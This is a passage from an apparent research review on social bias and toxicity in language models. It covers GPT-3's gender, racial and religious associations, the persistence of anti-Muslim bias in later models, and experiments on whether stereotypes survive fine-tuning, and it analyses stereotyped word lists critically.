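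In the third test, Brown and colleagues counted the adjectives and adverbs GPT-3 used to describe men and women. They generated 800 continuations of 50 tokens each for openings such as "She was very" and "He would be described as", then listed the words most skewed towards one gender. The women's list included "beautiful", "gorgeous", "petite" and "bubbly", and the men's included "large", "lazy", "fantastic" and "jolly". Only three of the 20 words on the two lists were more frequent than the average word for that gender. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with female pronouns, but "bubbly" appeared only 12 times. The count for "beautiful" is enough to show an emphasis on women's looks, but a second run could easily have replaced rarer words such as "jolly".

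The same emphasis appears in longer texts. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) found that feminine characters in GPT-3's stories were more associated with family and appearance than masculine characters were. The stories also described feminine characters as less powerful, even when the prompt used a verb suggesting high power.

### Race and religion

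For race, Brown and colleagues used openings such as "The Asian man was very" and "People would describe the Black person as", and again generated 800 outputs for each. They took the words that occurred disproportionately often with each race and looked up their scores in SentiWordNet, a dictionary of word sentiment. On the scale they used, "wonderfulness" scores 100, "sloping" 0 and "horrid" −87.5. "Asian" had the highest sentiment in three of the seven models, and "Black" had the lowest in five. The gaps narrowed slightly in the larger models.

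Brown and colleagues add two cautions about these results. The openings forced the model to talk about race, so the outputs don't show how it writes about people when nobody has raised the subject. A word's sentiment can also reflect history rather than contempt. For example, a passage about slavery will contain many negative words even if it is entirely sympathetic to enslaved people.

For religion, the GPT-3 paper lists the words that appeared more often with one religion than with the others in text generated from openings such as "Christians are". The table gives the largest model's ten most favoured words for each religion, in alphabetical order.

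| Religion | Most favoured words |
|---|---|
| Atheism | agnostics, arrogant, characterized, complaining, cool, correct, defensive, mad, theism, theists |
| Buddhism | Burma, enlightenment, fellowship, Japanese, monk, Myanmar, non-violent, reluctant, vegetarians, wisdom |
| Christianity | attend, comments, continue, Egypt, execution, grace, ignorant, judgmental, officially, response |
| Hinduism | Africa, BJP, caste, celebrated, cows, dharma, Kashmir, Modi, originated, Pakistani |
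| Islam | Allah, charities, fasting, Levant, non-Muslim, pillars, prophet, sheikh, source, terrorism |
| Judaism | Arabs, blacks, game, gentiles, race, racists, Russian, Semites, smartest, whites |

Many of these words simply describe the religion, such as "fasting" for Islam, and others look like accidents of sampling. "Terrorism" is the most worrying entry, and "violent" and "terrorist" were also among the top 40 words for Islam. The lists give no frequencies, so they don't show how many of the 800 continuations mentioned terrorism.

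Brown and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary and say that it misses biases even within gender, race and religion. They counted only male and female pronouns, and they call their choice of categories subjective. They also warn against treating the removal of bias as a matter of improving a metric.

### Violent completions about Muslims

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how often one prompt led to violent text, which the GPT-3 paper had not reported. They gave the davinci model "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions contained violent language. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", the figure was about 15%, and it was lower still for other religious groups. With 100 completions, the margin of error on the 66% is about nine percentage points either way, far too small to explain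 the gap.

Abid and colleagues identified violent completions with a list of keywords, including "shooting", "bomb", "attack" and "shot", and counted partial matches. This crude method would count one of their own sample completions, in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka" in a bar, as violent. It would also count a story in which Muslims were the victims of an attack. Matches like the vodka one should occur for every religion, so they may inflate the 66% without explaining most of the difference between Muslims and Christians. The violent completions varied in weapon and setting, which suggests that GPT-3 had learned a general association rather than memorised a few headlines.

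In another test, Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3 the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" to complete. The model produced "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. When "Jewish" replaced "Muslim", it produced "money" 5% of the time.

They also tried to lower the violent share by putting a short positive sentence before the opening, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives and 500 prompts, violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. In another 120 prompts using the six most effective adjectives, the share fell to 20%, still above the figure for Christians. The most effective adjectives did not contradict the stereotype. "Luxurious" worked well because it steered the stories towards money and restaurants, whereas "calm" made no significant difference. The prompts changed the topic more than the model's association of Muslims with violence, and they left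 its weights unchanged.

### From GPT-3 to a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning often leaves pretrained associations in place, so a developer with time for only a few tests could sensibly start with the ones found in GPT-3, which linked men with competence, women with appearance, Black people with negative words and Muslims with violence. But the developer would be wrong to expect 66% violent completions, or odds of 1 to 3, from a model trained on top of GPT-3, let alone from one built on a different base. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) warns that, because people use GPT-3 without further training, "any undesirable bias contaminates every downstream task". That claim is too sweeping unless it means only that a bias in the base model could turn up in any later use.

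Most forum models are built on a base model other than GPT-3. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, was trained on the Pile, a dataset that Gao and colleagues assembled. Filtered Common Crawl text makes up 18% of the Pile, compared with 60% of GPT-3's training mix. Medical papers from PubMed Central make up 14% of the Pile, and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums make up 5%. It also includes court opinions, patents and computer code.

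Gao and colleagues measured the sentiment of words that appear near the names of groups in the Pile. "Black" scored lowest of the racial terms, as it usually did in GPT-3's output, and "Asian" scored near the top. For religion, "Buddhist" scored highest and "Jew" lowest, just below "Muslim". Gao and colleagues suggest that "Jew" may score low because it is used as an insult. A developer who relied only on the GPT-3 results might test a Pile-trained model for hostility to Muslims but not to Jews.

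Some evidence suggests that the choice of corpus matters less than this implies. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) scores the sentiment of whole sentences that mention a demographic group and finds little variation between datasets for most terms. Sentences with "black" in a racial phrase were more negative in every corpus examined. Most other terms had neutral or slightly positive scores, whereas Gao and colleagues had found slightly negative ones for most terms. The two analyses measured sentiment differently, which was enough to reverse the sign. So the direction of a bias may be similar across web corpora, at least for anti-Black sentiment, but its size depends partly on how researchers measure it.

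Models trained on the same corpus can differ in their biases. All eight GPT-3 models learned from the same mix of data, yet on the Winogender occupation sentences the largest was more accurate with female pronouns, while most of the others were more accurate with male ones. A developer who picks a small model for a forum bot can't assume that it shares a large model's biases, or that it lacks them.

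The prompts are also a problem, because few forum posts begin like "Two Muslims walked into a", which sounds like the start of a joke. Abid and colleagues found that adding one sentence reduced the violent share from 66% to about 20%. The 66% therefore describes GPT-3's response to one particular opening, and a forum post surrounds the word "Muslim" with much more text than one sentence. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a more realistic approach, in which a program repeatedly rewrites questions to find those that draw out bias. A second model judges whether each answer contains bias that the user didn't ask for and that is irrelevant to the question. Some versions replace the name of the group with a hint, such as a first name.

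Many of the GPT-3 measurements also count words rather than harms. "Muslims are often blamed for terrorism that they condemn" and "Muslims are behind most terrorism" each add one to the count for "terrorism", although in a forum reply the first might defend a member and the second might drive one away. Fine-tuning could make one kind of sentence more common and the other less common without changing the total. Estimating harm requires reading the outputs or using a classifier that can tell such sentences apart.

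Above all, Brown and colleagues state that they did not fine-tune GPT-3. If fine-tuning changes the average gender score by Δ, the new score is −1.11 + Δ. A Δ of +1.11 would make the odds even, and a Δ of −1 would make them 1 to 8.2. The GPT-3 paper contains no information about Δ, which depends on the forum, the training method and the length of training. Δ need not be small, since adding the word "competent" to the prompt changed the average by −1.03 without any training. Other researchers at OpenAI later fine-tuned GPT-3 on texts chosen to reflect certain values, but they aimed to make it less biased, not to imitate a forum.

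Abid and colleagues came a little closer to testing an adapted model. They gave GPT-3 several short photo captions, each paired with a longer, human-interest description, and had it write more descriptions. The results were usually funny or touching, but turned violent when the caption mentioned Muslim clothing such as a headscarf. They call this fine-tuning but also describe the examples as part of GPT-3's context, which would mean the weights did not change. They report examples but no rate. The test still suggests that the association between Muslims and violence can persist when the model takes on a new style of writing.

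Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the "walked into a" test on InstructGPT and its successor, ChatGPT. OpenAI had made InstructGPT by retraining GPT-3 with human ratings, partly to reduce toxic output. The researchers expanded the list of violent keywords, then had people read the flagged completions to check whether the text attributed a criminal act to the group in question.

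InstructGPT produced little violence and showed only a weak bias against Muslims in 1,200 completions with religious labels such as "Muslims". Hemmatian and colleagues then replaced the labels with invented full names, built from first and last names common in each religion, and collected 960 completions. The rate of violence rose several-fold, and the bias against Muslims was significant. InstructGPT's retraining had apparently weakened the link between violence and the word "Muslim" much more than the link between violence and a typical Muslim name.

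ChatGPT produced violent text in response to the names at about the same rate as before, but its bias on explicit labels was many times stronger than InstructGPT's. That bias was still weaker than Abid and colleagues had found in GPT-3, partly because Hemmatian and colleagues used a stricter definition of violence. They conclude that further development had undone much of the earlier improvement. OpenAI may have changed several things between the two models, so we can't tell from the comparison which change was responsible. Because the bias fell sharply in one descendant of GPT-3 and rose again in the next, the original 66% can't be used to estimate the bias of a later model. A forum developer who starts from an assistant also has to consider names, because an assistant that is polite about "Muslims" may still write something violent about a member called Mohammed.

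### What developers report now

Developers now usually report bias in a system card, a safety report published with a new model. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, these cards cover the finished assistant rather than its base model. The bias section of OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has a single test, for what OpenAI calls first-person fairness, meaning whether a chatbot gives its own users worse or more stereotyped answers because of their gender or race. This test is closer to everyday use than asking a model to complete "The detective was a", but it doesn't measure what the model writes about third parties, which is the main worry when a forum bot discusses a group.

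Anthropic lists three tests in the card for Claude Sonnet 5: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark comes closest to testing stereotype bias because some of its questions, like those Zhao and colleagues used, have "unknown" as the right answer, and a biased model answers with a stereotype instead. In its summary for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports bias and integrity results similar to those of its earlier models.

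Much of the recent attention has gone to political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing political views with equal depth and engagement. Fortune (2025) reported the scores: 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. According to Fox News, OpenAI's own test found less political bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. These scores are weak evidence about the biases in the 2020 paper, because a model could treat left and right evenly and still assume that mechanics are men.

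The bias tests listed in the cards for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 don't cover versions that customers have fine-tuned. Unlike the GPT-3 paper, they also give no figures for the base model, so a developer can't use them to work out how much of the bias came from pretraining and how much post-training removed.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped admitting new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Someone who wants to train a model on a forum will increasingly have to choose one with downloadable weights, and only they will be able to test the result. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose models can't set one fairness standard in advance, because they don't know how people will use the models. It recommends that developers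 disclose what went into a system and evaluate it under different design decisions and inputs. For a forum model, that would mean publishing the base model's results and running the same prompts again after fine-tuning.

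## Stereotypes after further training: experiments that separate the two sources

To find out how much of a fine-tuned model's bias comes from pretraining, researchers change one stage of training and hold the other fixed. Their results look contradictory. Changing the base model usually had little effect on the final bias of classifiers, which sort text into categories, but most of the base model's stereotypes survived further training in models that write text.

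The experiments in this section test the bias transfer hypothesis, which Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. It holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over into the fine-tuned model and cause harm at its task. The paper compares upstream bias, measured before fine-tuning, with downstream bias, measured as the fine-tuned model performs its task.

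### Changing the base model of a classifier

Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa, a small language model that predicts hidden words in a sentence instead of continuing a text. They fine-tuned it for two jobs. The first was to name a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography. The dataset held over 400,000 biographies from Common Crawl, without their pronouns but with other clues to gender, such as "mother". For each occupation, the measure of downstream bias was

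share of she/her biographies labelled correctly / share of he/him biographies labelled correctly

RoBERTa recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones, a female-to-male ratio of about 0.77, where 1 means equal treatment. The researchers measured upstream bias by how strongly the base model associated each occupation with "she" rather than "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", after correcting for each pronoun's baseline probability.

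The second task was to flag toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's talk pages, the forum where editors discuss articles. Downstream bias here meant that the model wrongly flagged harmless comments more often when they mentioned a particular identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The test for upstream bias had the base model fill in the blank in sentences such as "Muslim people are ___", and a second model scored how negative its 20 most likely words were.

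Steed and colleagues then altered the base model in three ways. They skipped pretraining altogether and started from random weights. They added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. And they applied a debiasing method called SentDebias, which estimates the directions in which embeddings vary with gender and subtracts the part of each embedding that lies along them:

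ĥ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

where h is the original embedding, the vⱼ are the bias directions, and γ sets the strength. The standard value of γ is 1, and the researchers went as high as 50.

These interventions had little effect on the occupation classifier's bias. Its biases across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of a classifier that had no pretraining, and at 0.96 with those of one debiased at a strength of 50. Male surgeons kept their advantage at every debiasing strength. The toxicity classifier changed more. Without pretraining, its median bias fell modestly and its biases correlated at only 0.64 with those of the pretrained version, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. That comparison is hard to interpret because accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 67.4%.

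To weigh the two sources against each other, Steed and colleagues pooled the different versions in a regression. For biographies it was

log(downstream ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments

where the share is that of the occupation in the fine-tuning data, and the adjustments allow for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. The toxicity regression used the share of toxic mentions of each identity instead.

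| Task | Change | Associated change downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Upstream pronoun gap smaller by 0.3 | Ratio 0.5% higher |
| Occupation | 10% more she/her biographies | Ratio 6.5% higher |
| Toxicity | Upstream negative sentiment higher by 0.1 | False flags 3.7% higher |
| Toxicity | 10% more toxic mentions of the identity | False flags 6.3% higher |

The drop of 0.3 in the first row is large, matching the change that debiasing made to the base model's association between nurses and "she". But it had almost no effect, and the small effect was in the wrong direction, since weakening the upstream association with women went with slightly better recognition of women. The fine-tuning data therefore explain nearly all of the bias for occupations. The toxicity result is less one-sided, because an increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment, which is one standard deviation, has more than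 half the effect of the fine-tuning data. This comparison also depends on the size of the change chosen for each source.

### Cleaning the fine-tuning data instead

If the fine-tuning data cause most of the bias, cleaning them should remove it. Steed and colleagues tried this by discarding biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. The pattern of bias hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the patterns before and after. They point out that rebalancing changes how often a pronoun appears with an occupation but doesn't change the sentences. Nurses' biographies split equally between men and women can still describe the men and women differently.

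Steed and colleagues also removed every comment that mentioned identity terms from the Wikipedia data. The pretrained classifier's biases still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones. In a classifier without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned from web text that "gay" is often an insult and applied this to comments without needing examples in the fine-tuning data. But even a few mentions of a term in that data were enough to give a classifier with random starting weights the same biases as the pretrained one.

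Either the web pretraining or the talk-page comments could produce the bias alone, and the old pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both. The paper's headline finding, that upstream changes do little, therefore does not mean that a base model's prejudice is harmless when the fine-tuning data are clean. A developer who deletes every post about Muslims from a forum dataset may be left with whatever the base model already associates with Muslims.

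In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this with BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. They also found that altering the base model did little and that rebalancing pronouns did not help. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words closest to "he" or "she" in BERT's embeddings and fine-tuned BERT again. This reduced the bias for every occupation, which supports the idea that rebalancing fails because the sentences still contain clues to gender.

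However, their title overstates their findings. In the toxicity task, deleting identity terms helped only when the model had no pretraining, as in the original study. They also claim in the abstract that slight changes to word co-occurrence in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect on a pretrained model. This may be true of deleting gendered words, but it contradicts their result for rebalancing.

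### Debiasing that carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with changes made before the final fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while discouraging it from relying on identity words. Then they threw away its final classification layer, kept everything else, and fine-tuned it on new data with no further precautions. During the first step, training minimised

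ordinary loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction for text x when the identity word w is missing, the sum runs over the identity words in the text, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A classifier that calls "I am a Muslim" hateful but "I am a" harmless would have a large penalty.

In the simplest test, each step used a different half of the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful or not. The table shows how much the false alarm rate on texts about particular groups differed from the overall rate, so lower numbers are better.

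| How RoBERTa was trained | Gap on template sentences | Gap on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half only, no penalty | 21.50 | 35.64 |
| Both halves, no penalty | 17.67 | 37.44 |
| Both halves, penalty in the first step | 10.02 | 34.34 |
| Second half only, with penalty | 4.82 | 18.68 |

On template sentences, the early penalty cut the gap to less than half its size under ordinary fine-tuning, and the benefit lasted through a second round of training with no further bias mitigation. On real Gab posts, the improvement was within the margin of error. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning worked better on both the templates and the posts.

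Jin and colleagues probably got a different result from Steed and colleagues because their intervention changed more of the network. SentDebias edits only the embeddings, so later layers may still hold the association. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole network on the same kind of judgement it would later have to make. Steed and colleagues see no conflict between the results, because Jin's debiasing step is itself a round of fine-tuning.

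*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares BERT models of four sizes, pretrained from scratch on either Common Crawl text or English Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, larger models trained on Common Crawl were more negative about minority groups than smaller ones, while larger models trained on Wikipedia showed stronger gender stereotypes. After fine-tuning to detect toxic comments, however, both groups linked "gay" and "homosexual" with toxicity. This agrees with Steed and colleagues' account of classifiers. The models had only 11 to 110 million weights and 8,000 steps of pretraining, so they may have had less bias to pass on than a large modern model.

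### Swapping base models and datasets

The cleanest way to separate two causes is to cross them. Take two base models, A and B, fine-tune each on two datasets, 1 and 2, and measure the bias b of all four results. Then

effect of the base model = ½[(b_A1 + b_A2) − (b_B1 + b_B2)]

effect of the dataset = ½[(b_A1 + b_B1) − (b_A2 + b_B2)]

interaction = (b_A1 − b_A2) − (b_B1 − b_B2)

If the interaction is not zero, the dataset affects each base model differently. In the invented railway forum example, railway training raised one model's hostile answers from 20 to 60 per 1,000 and left the cleaner model's at 5. If we treat "no railway training" as the second dataset, the interaction is (60 − 20) − (5 − 5) = 40. Both ways of dividing the blame had counted these 40 answers.

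Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped fine-tuning datasets between two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The datasets were Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers used LoRA to train each of the four model-dataset combinations three times, with a different random seed each time.

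They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One is stereotyping, but most have nothing to do with social groups. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a model what share of resources to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

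Each model thus had a list of 32 scores, and the question was whether models with the same base or models with the same fine-tuning data had more similar lists. Itzhak and colleagues used the silhouette score, which for each model is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in its own group and b the average distance to those in the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means that they overlap completely. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. When the researchers compared answers to thousands of individual scenarios instead, the scores were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006. A clustering algorithm that knew nothing about the models' training split them almost perfectly by base model, with two exceptions. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

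The order is consistent, but all the scores are low, so the groups overlap heavily. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, so the effect of the base model can't be attributed to pretraining text alone. LoRA freezes the original weights, which may increase the base model's influence, although the Llama and Mistral results make this explanation less likely.

A test of a base model can miss a bias that its fine-tuned versions inherit. Itzhak and colleagues measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After each was fine-tuned on its usual dataset, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most models kept the sign typical of their base model, so the bias was inherited.

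### Following job stereotypes from web text to assistant

Researchers can trace a single stereotype through every stage of training when a model's training data is public. In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues did this for 220 occupations, using OLMo 7B and its pretraining dataset, Dolma. For each occupation, they counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned it, in up to 100,000 documents. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write over three million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the carpenter".

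Each occupation's score is the distance between its share of women and one half, so a score of 0.25 could mean 25% or 75% women. The table gives averages for three sectors and for all occupations.

| Sector | Web text | Base model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
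| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the imbalance in its training text, although part of the increase may come from how it was measured. Thaler and colleagues counted words in the web text but discarded any model output that mentioned both genders.

Post-training then made women more common in most occupations. In computing, training on example answers brought the shares of women and men close to even, but preference training made them uneven again. Healthcare support, which had been balanced, became unbalanced. The average after preference training is the same as in the web text, but for different reasons. Jobs associated with men also gained fewer women than other jobs, so the models still associated some jobs with men more than others. The fine-tuning examples may explain part of the shift, because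 61% of their gendered words were male, a smaller imbalance than in the base model's output.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in the newer Olmo 3. They asked four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training with rewards.

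The differences between occupations were far larger. Gadhia and colleagues fitted one set of occupation effects to all four versions. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist and 0.016 times as high for a mechanic as for an artist, so the secretary's odds were about 500 times the mechanic's. These pooled ratios can't show whether the gaps narrowed during post-training, but the separate results for each stage show that male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to be given to female characters.

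The fine-tuning data don't account for the change. Female words outnumbered male ones in the example answers by only 7.7%, and mentions of the 15 occupations mostly leaned male, so someone looking only at the data would have predicted fewer women. In both studies the base model continued a text while the later versions followed an instruction, so part of the shift may come from the prompts. The same problem would affect any comparison between a base model and a forum bot that answers questions.

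### How early the stereotypes form

Stereotypes appear early in pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or phrase, such as one calling people in Italy "lazy" and one calling them "diligent". The score is based on how often a model prefers the stereotyped version, with 50% meaning no overall preference. In OLMo 2 1B, the overall score rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, about 6.8% of pretraining, then stayed nearly level through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

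The same researchers computed PMI scores, which measure how often words occur together, for the stereotyped and alternative wordings in samples of the pretraining text. At the start of training, the scores were unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 on, the model tended to prefer the stereotypes that were more common in its training text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning which words go together.

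The long plateau in their result is weak evidence that early biases are hard to remove. Pretraining keeps feeding the model much the same mixture of text, so we would expect even an easily changed preference to persist. The stability during post-training is more informative, because the data are different by then.

Removing Reddit from the pretraining data had mixed effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text. Leaving Reddit out of the Dolma mixture brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests they used, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Removing any source, including Reddit, raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance on one test and the score for stereotypes about religion on the other.

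Chance may explain some of this. Among ten models trained on identical data with different random seeds, scores for physical appearance varied by 19.44 percentage points, while overall scores on the same test varied by only 3.94. The comparison of data mixtures used one training run per mixture, so a shift of a few points in a single category is weak evidence about Reddit's effect.

To see whether post-training had altered the stereotypes inside the models, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a sentence through a model normally, then again with random noise added to the name of the group, which weakened the stereotyped preference. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. The share of the preference that came back was

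(preference after restoring − preference with noise) / (normal preference − preference with noise)

A value of 1 means that this one state was enough to restore the whole preference. In three small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the states that mattered were in nearly the same places before and after post-training.

The researchers then inserted the restored state from a base model into the assistant built from it, and did the same in the other direction. Both swaps worked about as well as restoring a model's own state. The base model's version of the stereotype still worked in the assistant, so post-training had not replaced it. The strength of the preferences changed a little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

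This is good evidence that the associations survive post-training, at least in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It doesn't show that an assistant will produce stereotyped text in conversation, because the test only compares the probabilities of two prewritten sentences. An assistant could assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability and still never write anything like it.

### Why bias scores often fail to predict behaviour

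Some of the disagreement about bias transfer comes from how bias is measured. If a study finds no correlation between bias in the pretrained model and bias in the fine-tuned model, it may be because bias does not transfer or because the two tests measure different things.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, showed how serious the problem is. They examined the Word Embedding Association Test, then the most common measure of bias inside a model. For a word w, it calculates

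s(w) = average similarity of w to male words − average similarity of w to female words

and then compares the total for one set of words, such as those about careers, with the total for another, such as those about family. The researchers used simple embeddings, which have one fixed list of numbers per word. They made some sets less biased and others more so, and trained systems on each to detect hate speech or to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between the test and the systems' bias. Under most conditions it was absent or even negative.

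A later reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), traced part of this to the word lists. A test about careers and family is weak evidence of how a system handles pronouns for mechanics and nurses. When the lists came from the task itself, the correlations were moderate to high for the pronoun task but remained close to zero for hate speech. Even when the association test showed no bias (a score of 0), accuracy on the pronoun task differed by about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences.

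The choice of dataset can also create or destroy a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias at a task when both used the same data. The measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias when it was computed on a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns in its review of earlier work that different internal tests can disagree, and that a better score on one may leave a model's behaviour unchanged.

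More fundamentally, a model can hold an association that its task never uses, and fine-tuning can teach it to use one association and ignore another. Its internal bias score is therefore likely to differ from its behavior, and debiasing a model until that score looks good is a poor substitute for testing what it does.

### Do text generators inherit more than classifiers?

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, avoided mismatched tests by using the same measure throughout. Each model had to choose which of two people, identified by occupation, a pronoun in a sentence referred to. The bias score for each of 40 occupations was the difference between how often a model chose that occupation for "he" and for "she". They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further on example answers. The correlation between the two sets of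 scores was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. Giving a model instructions and examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, also preserved the pattern, as the researchers had found in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024).

These correlations describe the pattern of bias across occupations, not its size. Mistral's average bias, measured as the gap between men and women, fell from about 41 to 34 percentage points with instruction tuning. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt with 100 examples that contradicted the stereotypes cut the average bias by nearly half, from 28 to 15 points, but the jobs stayed in almost the same order and the correlation with the original scores was still 0.91.

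A high correlation also does not prove that the bias came from pretraining, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. Steed and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between a pretrained classifier and one that had never been pretrained. Two models can share the stereotype that surgeons are men because both learned it from text by people who hold it. The swap by Itzhak and colleagues is better evidence that text generators inherit bias from pretraining, though it mostly concerned other kinds of bias.

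Still, text generators might plausibly inherit more bias from pretraining than classifiers do. A classifier gets a new final layer with random weights, so at first it makes large errors on nearly every example, and the human labels determine what it learns to do. A text generator keeps its old final layer and continues to predict words, so its errors start out smaller. Most fine-tuning text also contains no correct answer to whether a mechanic is a man, and the model keeps its old preference where the new data don't address the question.

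The evidence only partly fits this explanation. The toxicity classifier kept its bias against "gay" after Steed and colleagues removed every comment with that word, so a classifier's bias can also come from pretraining. Text generators can change a good deal, as the growing number of women in Olmo's stories shows. Sivakumar and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Cao and colleagues that found no transfer after fine-tuning in either type of model, and they attribute that result to noisy data and mismatched measures.

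What the fine-tuning data cover may therefore matter more than the type of model. The occupation classifier was fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples of surgeons, which largely determined how it treated them. The toxicity classifier was fine-tuned on no comments about gay people, so its treatment of them had to come from pretraining. The studies can't settle the matter, because the classifiers had about 100 million weights while most of the generators had billions, and researchers usually judged the classifiers by their mistakes and the generators by their preferences. A proper test would fine-tune one base model both as a classifier and as a generator, on the same text, and apply the same measure to both.

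If coverage is what matters, a bot trained on forum posts should reproduce the forum's views on subjects its members discuss and much of the base model's output on everything else. None of the experiments above involved training a text generator on forum posts. A developer could test the prediction by training two different base models on the same posts, then asking both the original and forum-trained versions about groups that the forum often mentions and groups that it never does.

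## Toxic text after further training

Training on harmless data can make a language model less toxic or more toxic, depending partly on whether it starts as a base model or a finished assistant. The base model GPT-2 wrote less abuse after continued pretraining on very polite web pages, but it still wrote some. Most of the finished assistants that researchers fine-tuned on ordinary questions and answers became more abusive. The apparent size of these changes depends a good deal on how the researchers measured toxicity.

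### The worst of 25 texts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so only some of its responses to a given prompt may be toxic. Gehman and colleagues therefore had each model write 25 texts of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and scored all of them with Perspective API. They reported expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 texts scored 0.5 or more.

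Both numbers are much higher than the figures for a single text. If each text has a probability p of being toxic, independently of the others, the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 tries is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

If 2% of a model's texts are toxic, its toxicity probability is about 40%. If 1% are toxic, it is about 22%. The measure changes little near the top of the scale. A model that improved from 20% toxic texts to 10% would see its toxicity probability fall only from 99.6% to 93%.

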